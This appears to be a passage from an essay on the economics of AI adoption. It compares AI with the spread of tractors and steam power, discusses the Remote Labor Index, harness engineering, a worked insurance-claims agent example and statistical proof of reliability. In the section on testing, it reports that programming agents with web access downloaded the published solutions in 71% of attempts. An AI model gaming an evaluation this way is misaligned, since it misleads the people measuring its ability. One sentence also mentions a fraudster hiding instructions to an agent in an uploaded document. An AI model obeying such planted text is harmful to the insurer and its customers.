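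Gross uses this to answer the economist Sally Clarke, who argued that a lack of credit held corn farmers back. Around 1930, about 80% of Midwestern farms had a car but only 25% had a tractor, so evidently many farmers could afford a large machine. Farmers in the Dakotas were also among the first to buy tractors, although lenders there were foreclosing on mortgages at rates near 50%.

The Farmall arrived when it did partly by luck. International Harvester's executives voted in 1921 to stop funding it, but the firm's president saved it. Gross estimates that tractor use across the Midwest would have been about 26% higher in 1930 if tractors had spread as fast in corn country as in wheat country. Similarly, years of general improvement in AI could make little difference to some users until a model gains the one ability they need.

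### Steam power

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not overtake water as a source of power in Britain until after 1830. *Steam as a general purpose technology* (Crafts, 2004) found that steam contributed little to British economic growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention. Steam realised its potential only when high-pressure engines spread after 1850.

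Crafts's 2003 working paper of the same title gives the supporting figures. The costs below are not adjusted for inflation. The 1760 figure is for an engine at a mine, and the later ones are for a textile mill in an area with cheap coal.

| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Annual cost of one horsepower |
|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | £33.5 |
| 1800 | 35,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 160,000 | £20.4 |
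| 1870 | 2,060,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 (cost: 1910) | 9,659,000 | £4.0 |

Costs fell mainly because engines needed less coal. An engine from before Watt burned 30 pounds of coal to do work that took 12.5 pounds in Watt's engine, 5 in a high-pressure engine of the mid-nineteenth century and 2 in the best engines of the early twentieth.

Crafts estimated steam's effect on productivity by adding the gain from having more steam machinery per worker to the saving from cheaper power. Between 1870 and 1910, the annual cost of one horsepower fell by £3.9 after inflation. Across the 9.7 million horsepower in use in 1910, this saved 1.84% of national income, or about 0.05% a year over the period. In total, steam raised the growth of output per worker by 0.01 percentage points a year between 1760 and 1800, and by 0.38 points at its peak between 1850 and 1870.

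Better engines were only part of the reason for that peak. Railways, a new application that needed track, signals and a great deal of capital, supplied 0.26 of the 0.38 points. Steam power also grew more than fourfold between 1800 and 1830, when its cost in textile mills did not fall. Crafts attributes the long delay to the primitive science of the time, since engineers did not understand why high pressure saved coal until physicists had worked out the theory of heat. AI developers can test an idea in weeks or months, so there is little reason to expect as long a delay from this cause.

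### How fast AI agents are improving at paid work

Base models have improved much faster than engines or tractors did, though how much faster depends on the test. The Remote Labor Index is one of the more useful tests for forecasting economic effects because it consists of work that people have sold.

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests AI agents on 240 projects that professionals had already finished, most of them freelancers on Upwork. The projects include animation, product design, architecture, audio production and data analysis. The median project took the professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the averages were 28.9 hours and $633. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and must deliver the finished work without asking questions. Three people then compare the result with the professional's version. The agent succeeds if most of them think a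 reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good.

In October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects. These were mostly cheap ones, worth only 1.2% of the total value. Many failures were crude, such as corrupted files or an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. The best score had reached about 4% by February 2026, and the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5 in the middle of the year. Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November. The next best models listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, scored about 21%, so the latest jump comes from a single model.

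Part of the increase came from better harnesses and longer time limits rather than better base models. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) notes that the first agents had one hour per project. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety was allowing up to 24 hours.

The index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, as well as projects the judges could not easily inspect in a web browser, such as the server side of a website. It therefore contains a lot of visual work, which has been harder for models than text. In February 2026, when the best score on the index was 4%, the best model matched or beat professionals on 74% of the tasks in GDPval, OpenAI's test of mostly text-based office work. Brand and Burnham argue that even a very high score on such tests would not mean that AI could do whole jobs, because the tasks are so self-contained.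 They expect people to spend less time producing work and more time delegating and checking it.

The index may also understate how useful agents are. Judges ask whether the agent's work is as good as the professional's, but a client might accept a slightly worse logo at a tenth of the price.

Researchers often track progress instead by the length of the tasks a model can complete, measured by how long a skilled person would need for them. In software, that is now often a day or more. Anthropic reports that Fable 5.2 can work on an engineering problem for days, but that is the model's running time, and a person might need more or less. Task length is a poor guide to what models can do outside software. Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on freelance projects that had taken professionals longer. Current models can't transcribe music, which is quick for a professional, but they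 can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. An architect therefore can't learn much about when AI will be good enough for architecture from its progress on longer programming tasks.

### When AI becomes cheap enough to try

Anthropic charges $8 per million tokens (fragments of words) that a customer sends to Fable 5.2 and $40 per million that the model produces. Fable 5.1, which scored 17.9% on the Remote Labor Index, cost $10 and $50. Customers pay a fifth less per token for a model that succeeds more than twice as often on the index. But the bill for a job also depends on how many tokens the model uses, and agents use many on hard projects. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project and the other models up to $50.

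Suppose a client tries AI first, and hires a professional if it fails. This saves money on average when

$$p \times H > c + m$$

where p is the chance that the AI succeeds, H is the professional's price, c is the cost of the attempt and m is the cost of checking the result. If an attempt costs $150 and checking is free, a success rate of 15.8% makes AI worth trying on projects that would otherwise cost more than about $950. At 41.3%, the threshold falls to about $363. These figures are only illustrative, because $150 was a limit rather than the usual cost, Fable 5.2 may use more or fewer tokens, and success rates may differ between cheap and expensive projects. But the example shows how a better base model could make AI worthwhile for many more projects, even if clients changed none of their habits.

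Checking the work also costs money, and software cannot yet do it well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that accepted 17.9% of the work of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, while human judges accepted 6.25%. Freelancers may also respond to AI by charging less. Fewer projects would then pass the threshold, much as falling wages helped horses compete with tractors in the early 1930s.

### Missing abilities or unused potential

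Many firms use AI for much less than its test scores might suggest it can do. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues that adoption is slow mostly because models lack abilities such as learning on the job. New employees are often not much help in their first week, but they pick up the firm's preferences and learn from their mistakes. A model that cannot do this has to rely on what people have written down for it. If Patel is right, firms that make little use of AI are being sensible, as corn farmers were in 1920 when they kept their horses.

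Narayanan took the opposite view in *What will be left for us to work on*. He said that AI's economic potential "is already there" and is "not gated by capability". Even if the models stopped improving, he would expect firms to realise it gradually as they dealt with the obstacles one by one.

Narayanan and Patel disagree less than these statements suggest. Narayanan's obstacles are poor reliability, the difficulty of connecting AI to existing systems, professional knowledge that models lack, and regulation. A better model could remove some of these. One that learned on the job could pick up a firm's unwritten knowledge as employees do, so this obstacle to deployment may be the same problem as the missing ability Patel describes. Narayanan also suggested that people who struggle to get results from AI may know something about its practical limits that the industry doesn't, which is close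 to Patel's point.

Epoch AI, an organisation that studies AI, is a useful case because its staff have little reason to resist the technology. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on tasks that the staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The best two, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) then reported that none of six models, including the two in its title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. These results support Patel on whether AI can replace a worker. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan, because an agent that does two-thirds of a task could still be very valuable to a firm that reorganised around it.

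Cases where only the model changes, or only the firm, could separate the two explanations. If firms kept the same model for several years and got steadily more out of it, that would favour Narayanan's explanation. If their use of AI jumped within months of each better model, with nothing else changed, that would favour Patel's. The most direct test would be a model that really learned on the job. If Patel is right, firms would adopt it quickly, whereas if Narayanan is right, integration and regulation would still take many years.

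Freelance work is a good place to look for such a jump, because a client can try AI on one project without reorganising anything. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, found that demand for freelance work was shifting, and that AI-related projects had larger budgets and involved more hours. That doesn't look like AI simply replacing freelancers. But the study came out in the same month as Fable 5.2, too early to show any effect of the jump to 41.3%.

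### Erdil's case for twenty years

In *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, Erdil (2025) gave a median estimate of about 20 years until AI could do all remote work, and a 30% chance that it would take ten years or less. Erdil expected models to struggle with the messiness of real workplaces, and to become slower and more expensive as people gave them longer tasks involving images and software tools.

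Erdil put the total wages of everyone in the world who could work remotely at roughly $20 trillion a year, and based the estimate on when the AI industry's revenue might reach that level. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, would reach it in seven or eight years if its revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate. Erdil thought that unlikely, because such growth usually slows. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year on average in the 1990s, but after inflation it has doubled at most twice since 2000. Allowing for some slowdown extends the estimate from eight years to about twenty.

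Erdil estimated a similar date from the supply of computing. If AI needs about as much computation as a human brain to do the same work, it will overtake human work when the world's AI chips can match all human brains combined. In late 2024 Nvidia's data-centre chips had about 1/2,500 of that capacity. Erdil calculated that the world could have ten times the required amount in 20 years if prices keep falling at their recent rate and spending is $10 trillion a year. The comparison with the brain is the weakest part of the estimate, since nobody knows how much computation a brain does or whether AI will need more or less.

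Erdil wrote that no benchmark measured the ability to automate remote work. The Remote Labor Index appeared six months later, and the best score has since passed 40%. That score is a reason to expect faster progress than Erdil did, but the index tests self-contained projects, so it can't show when AI will be able to do all remote work. The argument about computing power holds up better, because even a model that could do every remote job would need enough chips to do them all at once. The costs also fit Erdil's expectation that AI's price advantage shrinks on harder tasks. An AI attempt at a freelance project could cost up to $150, while the median professional charged $200.

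Progress may also stall. Carlini (2025), in *My Thoughts on the Future of "AI"*, would not have been surprised if models surpassed human experts at most useful mental work within three to five years, or if they only became somewhat better and cheaper. Carlini, who was about to join Anthropic, compared AI with the American space programme. The programme's share of the federal budget grew about fortyfold in seven years, then halved within another five, and astronauts stopped going to the moon. AI has also relied on rapidly growing budgets, so it could slow down if investors lost patience. In the year and a half since, progress has been closer to the faster of Carlini's two outcomes, but it could still plateau.

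### Why fast improvement can delay adoption

Rapid progress also gives buyers a reason to wait. Manuelli and Seshadri included this in their calculation of what it costs to have a tractor for a year. Leaving out running costs, the formula is:

$$q = p\left[1 - \frac{1-\delta}{1+r}\cdot\frac{\gamma_t}{\gamma_{t+1}}\right]$$

Here p is the price of a new machine, δ is the share of it that wears out in a year, r is the interest rate, and γ is how much quality a dollar buys, this year and next. If 10% wears out, interest is 5% and new machines don't improve, a year's use costs 14% of the purchase price. That rises to 57% if a dollar buys twice as much quality next year, because the old machine loses value when much better ones go on sale. This hardly mattered for tractors, because their quality per dollar rose by only about 50% in 35 years, which would raise the yearly cost from 14% to 15%.

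Firms usually pay for a base model as they use it, so they lose little when a better one comes out. But their investment around the model, such as custom software, staff training and redesigned procedures, can lose value. If the next model will make a piece of custom software unnecessary, the firm has to earn back the cost of that software before that model arrives. The Remote Labor Index is a small example. It first ran some of the models in a harness that Scale AI had built, and within a year it had switched to standard commercial coding agents with minor changes.

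But a firm that waits goes without the benefits of AI in the meantime, and its staff learn less about using it. A cautious firm might therefore choose uses that are cheap to set up and easy to abandon, such as chatbot subscriptions, and put off the expensive ones. If many firms did this, AI use would be widespread but light. If base models then improved more slowly, some firms could decide to invest more in AI, since whatever they built would stay useful for longer.

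## Turning a model into a working application

Anyone can start using a chatbot immediately, but a firm that wants AI to do a whole job, such as settling insurance claims, needs an application, which takes much longer to build. An application includes a harness, the software that gives a model tools, information, memory and checks. Developers can often reuse a harness, but they have to fit the rest of the application to the firm's own rules, records and computer systems. In a 2025 conversation with the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly, Narayanan said developers were still at an early stage of fitting unreliable language models into software, which people expect to behave the same way every time.

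### An agent that settles insurance claims

Gary Rivlin writes in a 2026 article in Mint that insurers typically use AI to speed up the paperwork but keep every layer of review and approval. They would gain more from an agent that handled claims for minor car accidents by assessing the damage from the customer's photos, approving the claim and triggering payment almost at once. But Rivlin adds that firms usually have to build most of what surrounds the model from scratch, because their systems and procedures all differ.

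The builders first have to specify the task. They need to know which claims count as minor, what the agent should do when the photos and the customer's story conflict, and how much overpayment the insurer will accept in return for speed. If they leave these questions open, the agent will answer them differently from claim to claim. A better model can draft the specification and point out gaps in it, but the insurer has to decide how much overpayment to accept, and its claims and finance departments may well disagree.

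The agent also needs the information that a human claims adjuster uses. Some of this is in policy documents, repair price lists and old claim files, but adjusters also know things that nobody has written down, such as which garages inflate their bills. The old files can mislead the agent because they record past mistakes along with correct decisions. Better models can infer some unwritten rules from the files, but not rules that left no trace in them.

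How the agent gets the written rules also matters. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on banking conduct rules, with 156 cases for each combination of model and harness. One Qwen model handled 93.6% of cases correctly in a harness with a reviewer, but only 82.1% when it had to search for the policy. The choice of harness also clearly affected DeepSeek's V4 Flash, but had no detectable effect on its replacement, V4.1 Flash. Better models may therefore make this step easier, though two versions of one model are weak evidence.

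Then the builders connect the agent to the insurer's existing systems, which may include a decades-old policy database and a payment system that another company runs. A field in the database may have changed meaning over the years, or a payment may go out twice because the first request timed out. Poor connections can make a good model perform badly. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a programming test in which the same model and harness scored 19.1% through a minimal connection to the test and 73.4% through a complete one. Models already write connecting code quickly, but the insurer may still have to wait for the payment company to grant access.

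An agent's permissions have to balance risk against time saved. If the agent can pay any amount, it will eventually pay a very wrong one, and a fraudster might hide instructions to it in an uploaded document. But it saves little time if someone has to approve everything it does. A better model needs fewer written rules about how to behave, but the insurer would still be wise to have the payment system itself reject anything above, say, $2,000, as it might for junior staff.

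To test the agent, the builders can take past claims, remove the outcomes and compare its decisions with those of experienced adjusters. Removing every trace of the outcomes is difficult. When Liu and Han gave programming agents access to the web, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published solution in 71% of their attempts. A claims agent could similarly find the final payment in a later letter in the file. The builders also need many claims, because an agent may succeed on a claim one day and fail on it the next. Rerunning the same system on 45 hard programming tasks typically changed the result on 13% of them. Liu and Han calculate that a test of this size would detect a true difference of 13 percentage points only about half the time.

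An agent can also get the main decision right and still leave the job unfinished. *Harness-Bench* (Yao, Tan and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in seven harnesses on realistic office work. About half of the attempts earned at least 80% of the credit, but only a quarter got everything right. One task was to apply a policy to a set of cases. Of the 70 combinations of model and harness, 64 got the main rulings right, but 21 failed to cite an exception that applied to a case with a missing receipt. Four of the models cited it in every harness, so switching models can solve this problem. An insurer whose agent failed to cite such an exception might struggle to defend the decision later.

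Narayanan's *What will be left for us to work on* argues that better models don't reduce the total amount of testing. Each improvement makes AI a candidate for more jobs, and somebody has to evaluate it separately for each one.

The agent will still pass some claims to human adjusters, for example when someone is hurt or it suspects fraud. An adjuster has to start again if the agent's summary is poor, but may stop reading summaries carefully if they are almost always right. A better model passes on fewer, harder claims, and adjusters who no longer see easy ones get less practice.

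After the launch, repair prices rise, regulators revise their rules, and the supplier withdraws the model and offers a new one. Any of these changes can make the agent's decisions wrong without causing a visible error, so somebody has to keep checking samples of its work and rerunning the tests. Proving that the agent is reliable enough to run unattended takes further work.

### What earlier software cost to maintain

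Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), an American computer maker, learned in the 1980s how much maintenance a successful AI application can need. Its customers could choose from so many components that most of the systems it sold were unique, and somebody had to make sure that the parts in each order would work together. After DEC failed to write a conventional program for this, it turned to the computer scientist John McDermott, who built XCON, an expert system (a program that applies if-then rules based on what human specialists know).

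By 1986, XCON had processed 80,000 orders with 95 to 98% accuracy and was saving DEC an estimated $25 million a year, according to Middlesex University's *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*. But it had grown from about 750 rules in 1980 to 6,200 in 1987. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reported that about half of the rules changed every year, or roughly 60 a week. XCON still worked well, but it was getting harder to change, so DEC developed a new programming language and began rewriting the system in it.

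A language model could avoid some of this work, since it can work from a new component's manual without anyone turning it into rules. DEC would still have to supply the manual and check that the model used it correctly. Much of XCON's maintenance came from changes in DEC's products, which better reasoning by the software could not have prevented.

Later systems learned from data instead of following handwritten rules, but they also needed a lot of supporting software. In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), D. Sculley and colleagues at Google pointed out that only a small part of the code in a working machine-learning system does any learning. The rest collects and checks data, manages computers, and delivers and monitors results. They suggested that a mature system might be at most 5% machine-learning code and at least 95% "glue code", which connects ready-made packages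 to everything else. These figures were illustrative rather than measured, and the share of code is a poor guide to the share of effort now that AI can write glue code itself. They also warned that these systems are hard to change safely, because altering one input can affect how the system uses all the others.

Buyers of computers had to do some of the inventing too. In *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers* (1996), the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Shane Greenstein studied large American firms that could replace their mainframes with networks of smaller machines around 1990. The firms could buy the equipment, but each had to work out its own software and procedures for using it, which the economists called co-invention. They found that the cost of co-invention slowed the switch, and that firms with the most complicated uses for their mainframes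 tended to wait.

The insurer is in a similar position if its claims process is unusual. But if most insurers handle small claims in much the same way, one supplier could do most of the inventing and sell the result to all of them.

### How much the harness adds

Good engineering can make a model perform like a much larger one. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, expressed such improvements as a compute-equivalent gain:

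$$\text{CEG} = \frac{C'}{C}$$

Here C is the amount of computation used to train the model, and C′ is the amount it would have taken to reach the same score without the improvement. For example, Toolformer, a model trained to use tools such as a calculator and a search engine, beat GPT-3 on several tests of facts and arithmetic, although GPT-3 had taken about 20 times as much computation to train. The gain on those tests was therefore more than 20, and the extra training took only about 0.1% as much computation as the original training. Most of the improvements in the review had gains of more than 5.

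These figures don't isolate the harness, because Davidson and colleagues also counted better prompts, additional training and methods of choosing among many answers. They studied three kinds of software that organise a model's work but had enough data to estimate the gain for only one. That software produced a gain of more than 10 on a programming test but made the model about 80 times as expensive to run. The gains also tended to apply to one kind of task, whereas more training usually helps with many.

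Researchers have since compared harnesses more directly by running the same model in several of them. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) and *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) collected published scores, while *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports new runs of 66 combinations of model, harness and test. The table gives the lowest and highest scores for some of the models. The tests differ, so only scores in the same row are comparable.

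| Comparison | Model | Kind of work | Harnesses | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Programming | 6 | 33.6% | 53.6% |
| *From Question Answering to Task Completion* | Claude Opus 4/4.5 | Programming | 3 | 73.2% | 77.6% |
| *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Programming | 2 | 34% | 68% |
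| Li and colleagues | Claude Opus 5 | Command-line tasks | 5 | 30% | 57% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-6 Astra | Command-line tasks | 5 | 49% | 60% |
| Yao and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol | Office work | 7 | 66.5% | 73.1% |
| Yao and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | Office work | 7 | 25.9% | 65.1% |
| Liu and Han | Claude Opus 5.5 | Hard programming | 3 | 80% | 84% |

Some of the largest gaps come from mismatches between a model and a harness. Claude Opus 5 did best in the OpenHands harness and worst in PI, while GPT-6 Astra did the reverse. Li and colleagues traced part of the pattern to small design choices. PI sets no time limit on commands, so 34 runs hung on commands that never finished. GPT-6 Astra sets its own time limits on most commands, which suits PI. OpenHands ends a run when an agent keeps repeating the same failed action, and this stopped 48 runs in which another model, Kimi K3, kept sending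 an edit without its content. A developer who noticed such faults could fix them with a few lines of code, so a gap of 20 or 30 points doesn't necessarily mean that one harness is much more sophisticated.

Success rates usually differ little between well-made, widely used harnesses. Liu and Han ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent, a minimal harness that offers a single tool. On the 45 hard tasks, switching harness changed 13% of the results, the same share that changed when the same system was run twice, while switching model changed 26%. There were exceptions, such as a Qwen model that did 8 to 9 points worse in OpenCode, apparently because OpenCode doesn't prompt a model to continue when its answer reaches the length limit. METR (2026), which measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found no significant advantage for Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex over its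 own general-purpose harnesses. One of these was a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again.

Harnesses differ more in what they cost to run. With one model, a solved task cost about three times as much in Claude Code as in OpenCode, with no detectable improvement. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found that the number of tokens per solved task varied by a factor of up to 40. For an insurer with thousands of small claims, this could determine whether the agent is worth using.

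Stronger models generally depend less on the harness. Yao and colleagues found that models with higher average scores varied less between harnesses. In *From Question Answering to Task Completion*, the spread between harnesses fell from 20 points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to about 4 with the later Claude models, although the later models were tested with fewer harnesses. Claude Opus 5 is a clear counterexample to the general trend. The harness also still affects the share of tasks that a model completes perfectly, which varied by 9 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, the model with the highest average in *Harness-Bench*.

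These results suggest that the model affects performance more than the choice among good harnesses does. But nearly all of them compare one harness with another, so they don't show that engineering matters little. Without any harness, a model couldn't open a file. The tests also supply the data, instructions and access that the insurer's builders would have to obtain, so they leave out most of the engineering in the claims example.

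### When a new model makes the engineering unnecessary

*Harness design for long-running application development* (2026) describes a harness, built by an engineer at Anthropic, in which one agent plans a program, another writes it and a third tests it. The engineer asked in one sentence for a program for making video games. Claude Opus 4.5 alone produced a good-looking program whose games didn't respond to the controls. With the harness, the same model produced a program whose games worked, at more than 20 times the cost.

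Parts of this harness soon became unnecessary. An earlier model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, tended to rush to finish as it neared the limit on how much text it could take into account, so the harness then in use regularly restarted it with a set of notes. Opus 4.5 mostly didn't rush, so the engineer dropped the restarts. The new harness also had the model build one feature at a time, until Opus 4.6 could work for over two hours without that structure. All three models came out within about five months.

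The engineer kept the planning and testing agents. Without the planning agent, the model built less ambitious programs. When Opus 4.6 built a music production program, the testing agent found that the recording button captured no sound and that users couldn't move clips along the timeline. The engineer concluded that better models change which harness designs are useful without reducing their number.

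Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* (2026) reports that the company also removed over 80% of the standing instructions that Claude Code sends to its newest models, with no measurable loss on its programming tests. For example, Anthropic replaced detailed rules about code comments with an instruction to match the surrounding code. Some of the old rules were there to prevent rare disasters, such as deleting a user's files, and an average test score might not show whether such disasters had become more common.

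All of these deleted parts made up for weaknesses in a model. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that harnesses contain assumptions about what a model can't do, which go out of date as models improve. An insurer's price lists, payment limits and test claims contain facts and decisions about the insurer instead, so they should stay useful when the model changes. The test claims become more useful, since the insurer needs them to check each new model. A firm worried that its investment will lose value could therefore start with these and keep its harness simple.

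### Decide, execute, deliver

Software development shows how much of a job can remain after AI takes over its central task. In *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) divide the work into three layers: deciding what to build, executing the plan by designing and writing the program, and delivering the result, which includes testing, maintaining and taking responsibility for it. They argue that AI has greatly shortened execution but left the other two layers largely unchanged. In his keynote, Narayanan estimated that execution had been "maybe one-third" of the work.

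If a share f of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole job speeds up by

$$\text{speed-up} = \frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

If f is one-third and coding becomes instant, the second term disappears and the speed-up is 1 ÷ ⅔, or 1.5. A team that used to finish two projects a year would finish three. The speed-up depends heavily on f. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a 2019 review in which developers spent between 9% and 61% of their time coding, depending on the study. Instant coding would make developers only 1.1 times faster at 9% and about 2.6 times faster at 61%.

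According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a study of 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30% more releases. If coding became eight times faster and nothing else changed, a 30% gain would mean that coding had been about 26% of the work, which is close to Narayanan's estimate of a third. This is only a rough check, because agents may write longer code than people do for the same purpose, and each release may now contain more.

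Larger gains require AI to shorten the other two layers as well. If coding were instant and AI also cut the remaining work by a quarter, the whole job would go twice as fast. If it cut the remaining work by half, the job would go three times as fast.

This has started to happen at the AI companies. The planning agent in Anthropic's harness turned a one-sentence request into a specification with 16 features, which is part of deciding what to build, and the testing agent did part of the delivery. After a conversation about how Anthropic uses its own products, Simon Willison, a developer who writes about AI tools, reported that an AI agent now lands 65% of the Claude Code team's product changes. The team increasingly relies on automated review for the outer parts of the product, while people still review critical changes. Anthropic reports that it now merges more than ten times as many code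 changes each day as it did before, though some of the growth may come from hiring. The system that stores and combines the changes became its biggest development bottleneck, and moving to a new one took five months.

Epoch AI examined the public code for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's accepted changes would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. For someone working an eight-hour day, that is at least a threefold gain, whereas making coding instant would give only a 1.5-fold gain if coding were a third of the job. However, AI models made the time estimates, and work accepted on one day may have taken several days to plan and write.

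Elsewhere, checking still takes a lot of time. In a collection of sessions from open-source developers, only 44% of the code that agents wrote made it into the developers' saved changes, according to Narayanan and Kapoor. Code from developers who left nearly everything to the agent introduced security weaknesses at nine times the rate of code that people wrote alone. The developers had volunteered to share their sessions, so they may not be typical. AI companies aren't typical either. Anthropic tests new Claude Code features on its own employees first, but an insurer can't easily find people willing to test a faulty claims agent.

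Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect the outer layers to become much thinner. They argue that as AI takes over some decisions, people will move on to harder ones, and that law and professional norms can keep people accountable for the result. This is a good argument that software engineers will still have work, but a weaker one about speed, because developers could make harder decisions and still finish each project much sooner.

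### Engineers placed with customers

AI companies now send their own staff, known as forward-deployed engineers, to build applications inside customers' firms. According to *Forward Deployed Engineers and the Future of AI Engineering*, the software company Palantir created the role about two decades ago, when it sent engineers to work on secure government networks that had no outside connection. At OpenAI, these engineers handle a project from the first customer discussions to launch, according to TechScoop's *Why Forward Deployed Engineers Are Becoming the Delivery Layer for Enterprise AI* (2026). OpenAI judges them partly by whether the customer's staff use the result.

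Spending commitments for forward-deployed engineering rose sharply in 2026. Forrester's *Forward-Deployed Engineers Are The Training Wheels For AI Reinvention* (2026) counted roughly $9 billion from four companies between 4 May and 15 July. The investor Tomasz Tunguz put the 12-month total at about $9.75 billion: $4 billion for OpenAI's new Deployment Company, $2.5 billion from Microsoft, $1.5 billion for a joint venture between Anthropic and several investment firms, $1 billion from Amazon and $0.75 billion from Google Cloud. OpenAI's venture started by buying Tomoro, a 150-person consultancy, according to Activant Capital's *Forward Deployed Lock-In* (2026). To hire faster, Google reportedly cut its interviews for the role from several weeks to as little as two days, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*.

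These financial commitments don't show how many projects succeed or how long each takes. Suppose an engineer costs $400,000 a year and a project needs five of them for six months. The full $9.75 billion would then pay for 9,750 projects, which is a lot for a new line of business but few compared with the number of large and medium-sized firms in the world. Six months may also be optimistic, since Anthropic needed five months to replace one of its own internal systems, even with its own engineers and models.

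Denain and Hutcheson (2026), in *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, see the demand for these engineers as a hint of how hard it is to deploy AI inside companies. If better models were about to make this work unnecessary, AI companies would have less reason to spend billions on it. But AI companies may also want to win customers before their rivals do, and a firm whose claims process depends on one supplier's engineers will find it harder to switch suppliers.

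The spending could also speed up later projects. Engineers who build a claims agent for one insurer learn which connections, tests and permissions the next insurer is likely to need, and their employer can turn some of that knowledge into a standard product. Applications could spread through the industry quickly if the tenth insurer takes a tenth of the work of the first, but if it takes nearly as much, the number of skilled engineers will limit the pace unless AI agents can do the integration themselves.

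## Making an application reliable enough to run unattended

An agent that settles nine out of ten minor accident claims correctly makes a good demonstration. If an insurer let it pay customers unattended, it would get a tenth of the claims wrong, and nobody would know which ones. A small team can often build the demonstration in a few weeks, but making the failures rare enough may take years, and proving that they are rare may take years too.

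### How errors compound

Long jobs are harder than short ones because an agent has to get more steps right. If it succeeds at each step with probability p, regardless of how the other steps went, its chance of getting through n steps without a mistake is

$$P(\text{finish}) = p^n$$

At 99% per step, the agent finishes a 100-step job only 37% of the time. At 99.9%, it finishes 90% of the time.

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
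|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

Similar arithmetic applies to the length of a task. METR usually reports the length of task that a model can complete half of the time. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord suggested that an agent might be equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. If so, a model that completes half of all eight-hour tasks can reach a 99% success rate only on tasks of about seven minutes or less.

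Real agents can do better than this because they sometimes notice and repair their mistakes. If an agent makes a mistake at 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1% of steps stay wrong, and it completes a 100-step task correctly about 90% of the time. Repair works well in programming because a broken program often crashes or fails a test. This is probably one reason agents can finish programming tasks with hundreds of actions. But an agent that overpays a claim gets no error message, and the customer may not complain.

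Failures can also cluster in particular jobs. Suppose an agent gets every step wrong in one job out of a hundred and never makes a mistake in the others. Its average success rate per step is 99%, and it also finishes 99% of its jobs. An insurer could use this agent safely if the insurer could recognise the bad jobs in advance, for example because they all involved motorcycles.

### Proving that failures are rare

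A system that never fails in testing may still fail later. If its true failure rate is p, it has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest failure rate that the trials leave plausible, at 95% confidence:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an insurer's AI agent settles 300 claims without a serious error, the statistical rule of three lets the insurer conclude only that the rate of serious errors is below about 1%. To show that the rate is below one in 10,000, the insurer needs 30,000 claims without a serious error. A large insurer may handle that many small claims in a few months, but one with 5,000 a year would need six years.

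Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied this reasoning to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans were dying on the roads at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars were no deadlier, a company would have to drive them about 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need 12.5 years. Measuring the cars' death rate to within 20% would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

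The calculation assumes that the trials resemble later conditions and that the system doesn't change. An insurer that tests its agent in a mild year learns little about how the agent will handle claims after a hailstorm. Replacing the model also weakens the old evidence, since the new one may fail on different claims. But software like this is faster to retest than a car. An insurer that has 30,000 old claims with trustworthy answers can run a new model on all of them in a day.

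### Self-driving cars

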